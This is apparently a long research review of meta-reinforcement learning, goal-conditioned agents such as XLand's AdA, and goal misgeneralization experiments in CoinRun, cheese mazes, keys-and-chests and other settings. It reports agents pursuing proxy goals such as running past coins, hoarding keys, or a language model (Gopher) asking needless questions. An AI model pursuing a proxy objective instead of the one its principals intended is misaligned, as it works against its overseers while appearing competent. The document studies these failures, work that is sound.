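The algorithm counts the reward for the whole block, so the agent has a reason to explore. A slow first episode lowers the total only a little if the agent learns from it where the target is for the rest. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes slow learning in the weights across tasks and fast adaptation in the memory within each task.

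The weights hold what the tasks have in common, such as how to search a maze, so they can stay fixed after training. Facts about the current maze go into the memory. Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero before testing, so any improvement within a block had to come from the memory.

Duan and colleagues argue that an agent is forced to use its experience as long as different tasks require different strategies. Reading a stated goal is useful under much the same condition. Wang and colleagues checked that their agent depended on its rewards. They trained it on pairs of levers, each lever paying out with its own unknown probability, and gave it 100 pulls per pair. When they removed only the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance. Stooke and colleagues reported no such test for the goal input in XLand.

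The trained networks can be very good at this. Duan and colleagues compared theirs with strategies that people had designed for the problem, using sets of 5, 10 or 50 levers. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, the network's average total reward was 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, one of the best of these strategies, and 49.9 for random pulling. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network fell behind the Gittins index, 438.9 to 463.7. But a network of the same design matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the network was capable of a better strategy that reinforcement learning had not found. Reinforcement learning could likewise fail to teach a network to use a goal input, even when using it would increase the reward.

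In Duan and colleagues' mazes, the target was always a red block, so the agent only had to discover its location. They trained the agent on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each, and tested it on 1,000 others. Its successful routes took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Sometimes, though, the agent found the target in the first episode but forgot its location and kept exploring in the second.

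An experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to giving the agent a new objective. They adapted a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow had set for monkeys. The agent saw two photographs and received a reward of 1 for turning towards one of them and −1 for turning towards the other. The rewarded photograph stayed the same throughout a block of trials, but the two swapped sides at random, so position didn't predict the reward. In tests with photographs it had never seen, the agent guessed on its first choice and picked the rewarded photograph every time after that. Not every training run got this far; with the better of two architectures, 43% reached the maximum score.

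The agent could treat any picture as the target after a single reward, a kind of flexibility that deference also requires. But it learned this under fixed rules, with exactly one of two pictures earning a reward and that picture staying the same throughout the block.

### A stated goal with hidden rules

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in an agent, AdA, that receives a stated goal and also sees its rewards. They trained it at DeepMind in XLand 2.0, which adds production rules to the original playground. When a rule's condition comes true, the rule replaces the objects in the condition with a list of new ones. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace the pair with a purple cube.

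The goals are simpler than in the original XLand. Each is a single relation, such as holding a black cube, or the negation of one. AdA always receives the goal, encoded as six numbers that identify the relation, the shapes and colours of the two things it relates, and whether the goal is negated. But the rules may be partly or completely hidden. AdA's input may show only that a rule exists, or it may show the rule with one of the objects or the relation masked.

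In one test task, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. One hidden rule creates the cube from a pair of other objects, and another destroys objects that the agent needs. The agent knows the goal but must experiment to find out how to achieve it.

Along with its goal and any visible rules, AdA receives an image of what is in front of it, information about what it is holding, its last action and reward, and the time and number of episodes remaining. Each episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and a training block contains one to six episodes. (Bauer and colleagues call a single run a trial and the whole block an episode, while Duan and colleagues do the reverse.) AdA's memory is a transformer, a network that can use information from many earlier steps. A plain recurrent network of the kind used in 2016 could not adapt on these tasks.

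#### The training tasks

XLand 2.0 allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. The designers generated a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. For each game, they drew the goal at random, then built a chain of one to four rules that the agent had to trigger to obtain the objects in the goal. They added up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce only irrelevant ones.

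With this procedure, an agent that can see the rules can probably infer part of the goal from them. The useful chain leads to an object in the goal, while the dead ends lead only to irrelevant objects. The agent might therefore follow the useful chain to its end and identify the object it needed without reading the goal. Hiding the rules removes this cue, although even with it the agent would not know whether to hold the object, place it near something or keep it away from something.

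A curriculum chose which tasks AdA trained on. Bauer and colleagues compared two methods with drawing tasks uniformly from the pool:

- *No-op filtering* resembles the filter in the original XLand, but it compares the agent with a policy that does nothing instead of one that acts at random.
- *Prioritized level replay* keeps an archive of tasks with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. The estimate is the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its own future reward.

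Both methods greatly improved performance, and prioritized level replay was better, especially when the agent had many episodes in which to adapt. The designers based its estimate on the last episode of each block, because errors in earlier episodes may only mean that the agent is still exploring. That makes sense for training adaptation, but it doesn't specifically encourage the agent to read its goal. If an agent ignores its goal, discovers by accident what earns reward, and is doing well by the last episode, the task looks solved and drops out of the archive.

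#### Results and the comparison with people

The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. Bauer and colleagues tested it on 1,000 tasks with games and world layouts it had not seen in training. Its score improved with more episodes on over 80% of them. In the task with the missing black cube, it tried different pairs of objects during its first episodes, then collected the right ones more and more directly. With eight episodes, its final score was close to that of a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks.

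To compare AdA with people, the researchers recruited 100 players and gave them 23 practice tasks, then 30 tasks designed by hand. Each player attempted each task with only one block length, because they would have remembered the task in a second block. Players could read the goal and the visible rules for as long as they liked before each episode. The median scores of both AdA and the players rose with the number of episodes, and AdA's rose at least as steeply on most tasks. Absolute scores are harder to compare, because the players reported lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required pushing two objects together with a third, and AdA could solve some that people couldn't, probably because those required very precise control.

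#### Whether AdA reads its goal

AdA can see which states earn a reward, so its improvement over a block is poor evidence that it reads its goal. Its first episode is better evidence, because the reward stays at zero until the goal is met, and the agent can't learn what the goal is from rewards until it has achieved it once. When the goal requires a chain of several hidden rules, an agent that ignored the goal would rarely achieve it by accident. AdA's first-episode scores matched those of an agent trained only on one-episode blocks, so being able to learn from later attempts had not made AdA noticeably worse at the first one.

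As in the original XLand, two of the hand-designed tasks differ only in whether the goal is the yellow cube or the black one. Bauer and colleagues measured the total reward in the last episode of a block, so an agent given several episodes could take the wrong path, earn nothing, and still score well by trying the other path later. Only blocks of one episode would show whether the agent had used its goal to choose a path.

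The researchers did run a proper swap test on a different input, the number of episodes remaining. An ideal agent might explore more in its first episode if it has seven more to come. They compared AdA's first-episode scores in blocks of one episode and blocks of eight, and the scores were almost identical at every percentile. Although AdA is a large and capable agent, it had apparently not learned to use this input in any way that affected its score. The researchers suggest that the best policy for these tasks may not need the input, or that training discouraged its use by rewarding every episode and giving less weight to later rewards.

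AdA could also learn from a demonstration. A version of AdA that had been trained further on the test tasks took control for the first episode while AdA watched through the same camera, and then AdA continued alone. AdA did better on the median task than without the demonstration, although it had never trained with one. On tasks that needed only one or two rules, it usually triggered the right rule straight away. The demonstrator always pursued the goal AdA had been given. A demonstrator with a different goal would have made this a cue-conflict test like the one Shah and colleagues ran with their anti-expert.

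### An open version that hides the goal

DeepMind did not release XLand, and training AdA took five weeks on 64 specialized chips. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) therefore built *XLand-MiniGrid*, an open-source version on a flat grid. It needs much less computing power and can simulate millions of steps per second. Each task again has a goal and a tree of rules that produce the necessary objects. It comes with ready-made sets of one million or three million tasks, the hardest of which have up to 18 rules. Objects start in new random positions in each episode.

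Nikulin and colleagues generated their tasks in much the same way as XLand 2.0, but in their main experiments the agent sees neither the rules nor the goal. It has to infer both from its rewards, as in the 2016 experiments, although users of the software can choose to supply them. A result from XLand-MiniGrid in this default form is therefore evidence about inferring a goal, and an agent that does well there may never have been given one to read. The recurrent agents that Nikulin and colleagues trained had difficulty with even the simplest set of tasks, which has no production rules, especially when tested on new tasks.

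Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, used the same environment to test what happens when the agent does receive a statement of what to do. A language model breaks each task into sub-goals, writes a sentence for each one and writes code that detects when the agent has achieved it. The agent earns an extra reward for each sub-goal, and its policy receives the current sentence as a vector. The researchers trained agents on up to ten tasks at once, with and without each of these additions:

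| Vector for the sub-goal | Rewards for sub-goals | Result as the number of tasks grew |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Failed to generalize |
| Yes | No | Weak learning that soon deteriorated |
| No | Yes | Learned several tasks, but struggled |
| Yes | Yes | Kept a high success rate with ten tasks |

Giving the agent a sub-goal vector did little by itself, presumably because the agent earned rewards too rarely to learn what the vectors meant. With frequent rewards but no vector, it could not tell which sub-goal was active. The agent with both also solved a new task combining familiar sub-goals, such as picking up a blue key. Ten training tasks and one new combination are a very small sample, but the comparison separates the effect of having a reason to read a goal from the effect of having enough feedback to learn how.

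### Objectives given as examples

A list of states and rewards can express objectives that are hard to put into a formula. To use such a list, an agent has to convert it into an input for its policy. Touati and Ollivier (2021) do this with forward-backward representations in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*.

Their method starts from the fact that an action's value depends on where it leads and what those places are worth. Let $M(s,a,s')$ be the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. For any reward function $r$, the value of the action is then

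$$
Q_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\, r(s').
$$

The visits don't depend on the reward once the policy is fixed, so an agent can learn about them without any reward at all. Touati and Ollivier train a family of policies, each with its own vector $z$, and approximate the visits of each policy by a product of two networks:

$$
M_z(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\, \rho(s').
$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of state $s'$ in the training data. The forward network $F$ describes where an action leads, and the backward network $B$ describes a state as a destination. Putting this into the first equation gives

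$$
Q_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\big[r(s')\, B(s')\big].
$$

The policy for $z$ takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. Setting $z$ to $z_r$ therefore makes the policy take the best action according to its own values under $r$, which is optimal if the approximation is exact. To estimate $z_r$ from examples, the agent multiplies each example state's $B$ vector by its reward and averages the results, and this average is the goal supplied to the policy.

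Touati and Ollivier draw random vectors $z$ during training instead of explicit reward functions. Each vector stands for a reward function that the network $B$ can express. In mazes, a simulated robot arm and the game Ms. Pac-Man, their agents did about as well as agents trained to reach stated goals, and could also pursue rewards that a single target state can't express. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) later found that the method reached about 85% of the performance of agents trained on each reward separately, provided that the training data covered the environment well.

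*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) trains agents on reward functions drawn from a mixture of three kinds: rewards for reaching a particular state, random linear functions of the state, and random small neural networks. For each function, an encoder turns example states and their rewards into a vector, from which a decoder has to predict the rewards of other states. A policy that receives the vector then learns to earn the reward. At test time, people supply examples from a reward function they have chosen, such as a reward for running in a certain direction, and the policy acts on the resulting vector without further training. The agents handled many such functions well, but their performance depended on the mixture, and agents trained on only one family of functions tended to do worse on rewards from outside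 it.

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) extended forward-backward representations to a simulated human body. Most random rewards for such a body lead to useless flailing, so they used recordings of human movement to steer the policies towards natural motion. The agent could then imitate movements, reach poses and pursue new reward functions without further training. The recordings make the agent more useful, but they also bias it towards objectives that people's ordinary movements serve.

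### How these agents go wrong

An agent that can see its rewards has some protection against misreading a stated goal. If AdA took "black cube" to mean the object in the north corner, it would fetch that object, earn nothing and have a reason to try something else. An agent in the original XLand would not get this warning. But the protection lasts only as long as somebody keeps computing the reward, and the main attraction of stating a goal is that people don't have to compute the reward.

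An agent that infers its goal from rewards may settle on a guess too early. Wang and colleagues trained some of their agents on pairs of levers whose chances of paying out always added up to 1. These agents did very well on new pairs of the same kind, but when the chances were independent, they did worse than agents trained on independent levers. Suppose one lever pays 70% of the time and the other 90%. An agent that expects the chances to add up to 1 and tries the 70% lever first will conclude that the other pays only 30%, an inference that would have been correct in every training task. It then has no reason to try the better lever, so it never discovers its mistake and misses about 20 rewards in 100 pulls.

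More varied training can make an agent slower to settle on one view of its task. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the chances of reward changed during each block, quickly in some blocks and slowly in others. The agent learned to give recent rewards more weight when the chances were changing quickly. But it learned this because its training included such changes. An agent that has never seen its objective change may not check whether it has.

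Examples can be ambiguous even when every reward in them is correct. Suppose the designers put the red ball in the north corner in 99 rooms out of 100 and shuffle the four balls in the other room. Each example shows the agent holding one of the balls, with a reward of 1 if it is red. Only about 0.4% of the examples distinguish "red" from "the ball in the north corner", so a list of 32 has an 89% chance of containing none that do. In that case, the agent has to rely on whichever reward function its training made more likely.

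A forward-backward agent can also lose the difference when the examples do contain it. Two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce the same vector whenever

$$
\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[(r_1(s) - r_2(s))\, B(s)\big] = 0.
$$

If $B$ recorded only which corner a ball came from, and the designers shuffled the balls in every room, then rewards for red, blue, green and yellow would all give the same vector. The agent would behave identically for all four, however many examples it received. A goal-swap test would reveal this only if the experimenter compared two objectives that differ in colour.

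During training, AdA earned a reward exactly when its stated goal was true, so following the goal and following the rewards always led to the same behaviour. That training therefore does not determine which of the two AdA would follow if they disagreed, for example if an experimenter gave it the goal of holding a black cube and then rewarded it for holding a purple one.

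## Agents trained on one fixed goal: CoinRun, mazes, and keys and chests

AdA's rewards always matched its stated goal during training. Researchers have mostly used simpler agents, which receive no goal as input, to study what happens when such a correlation breaks. Each of these agents had one fixed goal, defined only by the reward function, and some other feature of the environment was correlated with that goal throughout training. The experiments show how a correlation in training can produce a proxy goal, but they can't show how an agent treats a goal that somebody gives it.

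Koch, Langosco and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Langosco and colleagues added further tests the following year. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates every level, so an agent can't do well by memorizing a sequence of moves. Their agents saw only the screen's pixels and normally trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The networks had no memory, so unlike AdA, they couldn't learn from the rewards of earlier attempts.

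| Game | What earned a reward | What varied in training | What went with the reward | What the test changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | The course, with its obstacles and enemies | The right-hand end of the level | The coin could be anywhere |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | The layout | The upper right corner | The cheese could be anywhere |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | The layout, the background and the line's position | The line's colour and its shape | A yellow gem and a red line replaced the yellow line |
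| Keys and chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | The layout | Collecting keys, because there were twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests |

All four games meet Langosco and colleagues' two conditions for goal misgeneralization: the levels vary, and a proxy tracks the reward only in training. Koch and colleagues also suggest that an agent is more likely to pursue a proxy if it can't easily predict the true reward without the proxy. If so, a larger network may be safer, because it can better model the true reward.

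### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the enemies as well as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level and collected the coin only by accident.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of cases. The agents skipped the coin less often as this share increased. jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) published the same results on LessWrong in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. A reader there pointed out that 2% was enough to cut the failures to about a third.

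This result bears on the example of the lamp that shows the right colour 99% of the time. There, reading the goal added only one percentage point to the success rate, and it was unclear whether training would lead an agent to learn something with so small a benefit. The benefit in CoinRun is also small. If the coin is in a random place in 2% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end still gets the coin in at least 98% of the levels it survives, so going for the coin can add at most two points. Agents mostly learned to go for the coin anyway, although *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that such a small share of levels isn't always enough. It probably helps that a small share can still be a large number, since 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000.

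The same reader noticed that the agents also died or got stuck more often as the coin's position became more varied. An agent that dies halfway never reaches the end of the level, so the researchers don't count it as having pursued the wrong goal. So some of the apparent improvement may come from a loss of skill.

### What the actor and the critic learned

The training algorithm uses a network with two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that is a value function. During training, the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. After training, the critic has no effect on what the agent does.

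Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall at the end.

The researchers then made that wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the actor reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, even though the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The designers had rewarded reaching the coin, the critic assigned high value to reaching the wall, and the actor moved right. In the training levels, pursuing any of these three goals leads to the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues add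 that an actor could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the true value function.

This makes it risky to judge an agent's goal from its value estimates. In XLand, the estimates for different options were some of the best evidence that the agents read their goals. XLand's goal-attention module uses those estimates to select what the agent acts on, so value estimates and behaviour are more closely connected there than in CoinRun. But in an ordinary actor-critic agent, a value estimate that changes correctly with the supplied goal wouldn't show that the agent's behaviour also changes correctly.

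Looking inside the network can mislead in a similar way. *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of a CoinRun agent, had found signs that the network attached value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco tested that agent with the coin in other places, it ignored the coin just as theirs did. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote that study, said the agent was without doubt best described as trying to get to the end of the level. The later test with the permeable wall suggested that even this description was not quite right. The original test could not have shown this, because moving right and reaching the end were still the same thing there.

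### Cheese in the corner

In the first maze experiment, Koch and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they put it elsewhere in the test, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues later let the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner during training, which made the agents more likely to go for it in the test.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents in detail. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the upper right corner. They tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in roughly 71%. So the agent had learned both to go to the cheese and to go to the corner.

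Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner, using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for path length, which suggests that the agent was more likely to pursue the cheese when it was visibly close.

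An agent can therefore have a proxy goal alongside the intended one, and which it pursues can depend on the situation. If the experimenters had tested this agent in only a few mazes, it could have looked entirely reliable or entirely broken, depending on where they put the cheese. An agent that receives its goal as input might likewise follow that goal in some scenes and a cue in others. A cue-conflict test in one kind of scene would then be weak evidence of how the agent behaves in other kinds.

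### Colour, shape and the random seed

Koch and colleagues suspected that the corner and the end of the level had an advantage because the agent can reach them with a simple pattern of movement. In CoinRun, it only has to go as far right as possible. They designed the second maze to remove this advantage by placing the target at random, so the agent could only misinterpret the target's appearance. In the first version of the experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. In the 2022 version, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both results suggest that these networks rely on colour more than shape.

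In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in the second of these. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image made the red line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time.

Suppose an agent has no preference for colour or shape. If it can see only one object, it goes to that one, and if it sees both or neither, it picks at random. With the gem visible 80% of the time and the line 50% of the time, it would choose the gem in 65% of trials. This is well short of 89%, so the agent probably did prefer yellow, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if both objects were equally visible.

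Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Given a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. Given a yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. In this test, the seed alone determined whether an agent seemed to go by colour or shape. Most agents in both tests were as competent as before.

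They attribute this to how the agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. A network can learn to find a yellow line using either grid, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the green grid can still detect a green line, while one that relies on the red grid may barely detect it. With plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

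The explanation is incomplete. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, which appears only in the red grid, so the researchers expected no misgeneralization. Given a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers don't know why. They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found only one that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trains and tests a single agent would almost certainly miss this possibility.

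Other experiments have found the opposite preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents without a goal input in small mazes that each contained one target. Each agent's target always had the same colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then offered the agents 276 pairs of objects, including ones with new colours and shapes. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, with crosses having the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. A general rule about which feature a network will pick seems unlikely, at least for categories as broad as colour and shape.

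Brown and Young also retrained their agents on a second target. The agents kept valuing features of the first target, even those the second lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new target's other feature. As a result, training on the same two targets in the opposite order could produce quite different preferences. This differs greatly from training on goals given as input, because the goal changed only once and the agent received no sign of what it was. But it gives designers a reason to mix goals from the start instead of adding them one at a time.

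### Keys and chests

Keys and chests differs from the other games because collecting keys is part of the task. Suppose a training level has four keys and eight chests. Each key opens a chest, so the agent should collect every key. In a test level with eight keys and four chests, the last four keys are useless.

The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Training discounted rewards by 0.1% per step, so a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of the last chest by about 10%. The game shows the agent's inventory in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed there.

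Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because it comes up more often than the reward. They describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A reader commenting on the post by jbkjr and Langosco instead described the goal as collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. The two descriptions predict different behavior once no keys are left to collect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* says that a proxy goal for this game is difficult to define, and instead reports the average number of keys the agent carries. In the paper's distinguishing levels, the agent can reach at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys is a sign that it overvalues them.

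Of the four games, this one is the most relevant to the plan to train agents on varied supplied goals. Suppose the chests came in several colours, and in each episode the designers told the agent which colour to open. The agent would have to read its goal to choose the right chest, but keys would still be useful for every goal and scarce in every level. Varying the goal would therefore not discourage the agent from hoarding keys, and the designers would have to vary the number of keys as well.

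### A bad partner and needless questions

Shah and colleagues collected examples from other kinds of training, including the sphere-visiting agent that had to infer its goal and followed its partner through the spheres in the wrong order.

Another example involved Gopher, an early language model from DeepMind. Researchers prompted it with examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression contained two unknown quantities, so the model always had to ask for their values before answering. When the researchers then gave it an expression with no unknowns, it often asked a question anyway, such as "What's 6?" Gopher received its task as input and got the arithmetic right once its questions were answered, but it had also learned to ask questions before answering. It learned this entirely from the examples in its prompt, since its weights didn't change.

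Shah and colleagues also built two grid worlds in which agents pursued one fixed goal, with no goal input. In the first, the agent could collect apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Shields were very important during its short training episodes. In longer test episodes it should have moved on to apples, but it kept collecting shields. In the second, the agent earned rewards by chopping trees, and it never stopped learning, so there was no separate test. It learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped out the trees, when the best policy was to leave enough of them to grow back. The trees eventually returned and the agent recovered, which it couldn't have done if the designers had made extinction permanent.

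These examples are weak evidence of how common goal misgeneralization is, because the researchers were looking for it. In a companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, they recall how much they had to adjust each one. The partner-following agent needed no adjustment, since it came from a project on something else. For the needless questions, the researchers thought of a task in which gathering information might become a goal of its own, and the behavior appeared on the first attempt. The shields took a good deal of work, because the agent at first ran away from the monsters and the researchers had to make the monsters faster.

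The researchers also tried many ideas that didn't work. For example, they thought a language model that summarized news articles might learn to state facts about the real world, and would then invent facts when it summarized an essay that contained none. The model did sometimes make things up, but they felt it was doing "weird stuff" rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal, and they left the example out of the paper.

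### Whether the wrong behaviour is a goal

That decision depended on a judgement about what counts as pursuing a goal, and one can doubt the published cases on the same grounds. An agent that consistently does the wrong thing may have only a habit, not a goal. The rule "go right, and jump when something is in the way" explains nearly everything the CoinRun agent did. It also explains the permeable wall result better than a goal of reaching some place does, since the agent didn't stop anywhere. The existence of a reward function under which the behaviour is optimal doesn't show that the agent has a goal, because any behaviour is optimal under a reward function that gives 1 for doing exactly what the policy does.

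Koch and colleagues reply that they use "goal" in a modest sense, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. A system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behaviour. They don't assume that the network represents the goal explicitly. Their definition excludes the reward that merely restates the policy, since it adds no predictive information. jbkjr and Langosco acknowledged that this definition was informal and that a more rigorous one was desirable.

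Langosco and colleagues supplied one in 2022, using earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a policy takes through an environment. On the first, the policy is an agent that tries to maximize some reward function $R$, though it makes occasional random moves. On the second, it is a device $d$, a fixed rule that assigns an action to each observation without aiming at anything. Averaging over all the reward functions and all the devices under consideration, with weights $\eta$, gives the probability of the path under each explanation:

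$$
p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\, p(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\, p(\tau \mid d).
$$

The policy counts as goal-directed if its paths are more probable under the first explanation than under the second. If the researchers change the screen's contrast in CoinRun and the agent plays badly, that is a failure of capability, not goal misgeneralization.

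They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid. When the paths led straight to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. When the policy wandered at random until it came across a route it had memorized, the probability was only 0.07. Both results are sensible, but the researchers generated the paths with a script rather than testing a trained network. They concede that it is hard to choose good weights for the possible objectives and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The formal definition therefore doesn't settle the argument about CoinRun.

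Ngo and colleagues prefer a stricter notion, in which the network has to represent the goal internally, either as an explicit model of reward or as something implicit that plays a similar role. Applying this standard requires looking inside the network, as Mini and colleagues did with their maze agent. They examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a grid of numbers, and found that 11 tracked the location of the cheese. When they replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the numbers came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. They could often send the agent to a place of their choosing by altering one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels, although this worked less well for places far from the route to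 the corner.

This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese, the intended goal, as something to go to. But Mini and colleagues did not find a comparable representation of the corner, so the proxy might still be a general tendency to head up and to the right.

The agents' choices in Brown and Young's experiment also mostly fit a consistent ranking of the objects, as one would expect if the agents had goals. For each agent, the researchers used its choices between some pairs of objects to estimate a score for each object, then used the scores to predict its choices between the other pairs. In 89.73% of cases, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training had never required the agents to rank these objects consistently. But a set of reflexes of different strengths could also produce a consistent ranking.

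The disagreement matters because an agent with the wrong objective can use all its abilities to pursue it, which is why Koch and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous than incompetence. If the CoinRun agent only has a habit of moving right, it won't look for another way to the end of the level when something blocks its path. The mazes are harder for the sceptic to explain, because no fixed pattern of movement will take an agent to the upper right corner of every new maze. The agent has to take different turns in each one, sometimes moving away from the corner first.

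## Agents told only part of their goal

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes had no goal input, while the XLand agents received their goal as a complete formula. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied an intermediate case, a simple environment where the designers could specify some goals through the agent's input but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice of goal was often "inexplicable".

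The researchers still proposed an explanation, which they call implicit goal conditioning. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, much as the goal input would if it could express the difference. If this is right, the agent in effect has a second goal input that the designers don't know about, in addition to the one they control.

This is a small piece of evidence. The researchers presented it as a poster at the 2023 *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The workshop's call invited two-page reports or five-minute videos, a deliberately casual format meant to encourage new ideas, and limited final reports to four pages. Reviewers did consider soundness, but a short paper on one simple environment can show only that something happens and suggest why, not establish how often it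 happens elsewhere.

### What the input leaves open

Suppose a room contains a red ball, a blue ball, a red box and a blue box. The designers always want a ball, but in each episode they tell the agent only the colour they want. During training, the balls always lie by the door and the boxes at the back. The agent has to read the colour, since otherwise it would fetch the right ball at most half the time. But the input doesn't mention shape, so the agent has to learn that part of the goal from its reward, as the CoinRun agent had to learn about the coin. It can earn full reward either by fetching the ball of the given colour or by fetching whatever object of that colour lies by the door.

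If the designers then swap the balls and the boxes, an agent that learned the second rule will fetch the red box when the input is "red" and the blue box when it is "blue". It passes a goal-swap test, because colour is the only part of the goal that an experimenter can swap. Unlike the agent that took "red" to mean the north corner, this one interprets "red" correctly but has learned the wrong thing about a part of the goal that the input doesn't specify.

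The incentives change if the shape varies too. Suppose the designers want a ball in half the episodes and a box in the other half, place the four objects at random, and still supply only the colour. An agent that reads the colour and guesses the shape scores 0.5. Now add a lamp that is on in 90% of the episodes where they want a ball and off in 90% of the episodes where they want a box. An agent that reads the colour, then chooses the ball when the lamp is on and the box when it is off, scores 0.9.

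In the earlier room, an agent could do better by reading its goal than by following the lamp. Here, the lamp is the only source of information about shape, so the best policy follows it. This is a simple form of implicit goal conditioning, and training rewards it. If somebody later turns the lamp on to see better, the agent will treat that as a request for a ball. If the designers had also supplied the shape, an agent that read the whole input would score 1 and gain nothing from the lamp.

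### Which feature fills the gap

Brown and Young developed a method, called latent policy gradients, for predicting which feature an agent will pick when several fit the reward equally well. Their agents had fixed goals and no goal input, but they also lacked information about which features mattered. An agent that has only fetched red crosses, for example, has no evidence about whether the color or the shape matters.

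The method describes an agent's preferences with ten numbers, the same as the number of colours and shapes, instead of the 4.8 million parameters of its network. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Some features are more salient than others, meaning that the agent learns to value them faster. The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Without that complication, and starting from zero, training on a target with colour $c$ and shape $k$ gives

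$$
v_c = V\,\frac{s_c^2}{s_c^2 + s_k^2}, \qquad v_k = V\,\frac{s_k^2}{s_c^2 + s_k^2},
$$

where $s_c$ and $s_k$ are the saliences of the two features and $V$ is the total value at which training stops pushing the agent further towards the target. The reward pins down only the total, and salience decides how the two features share it.

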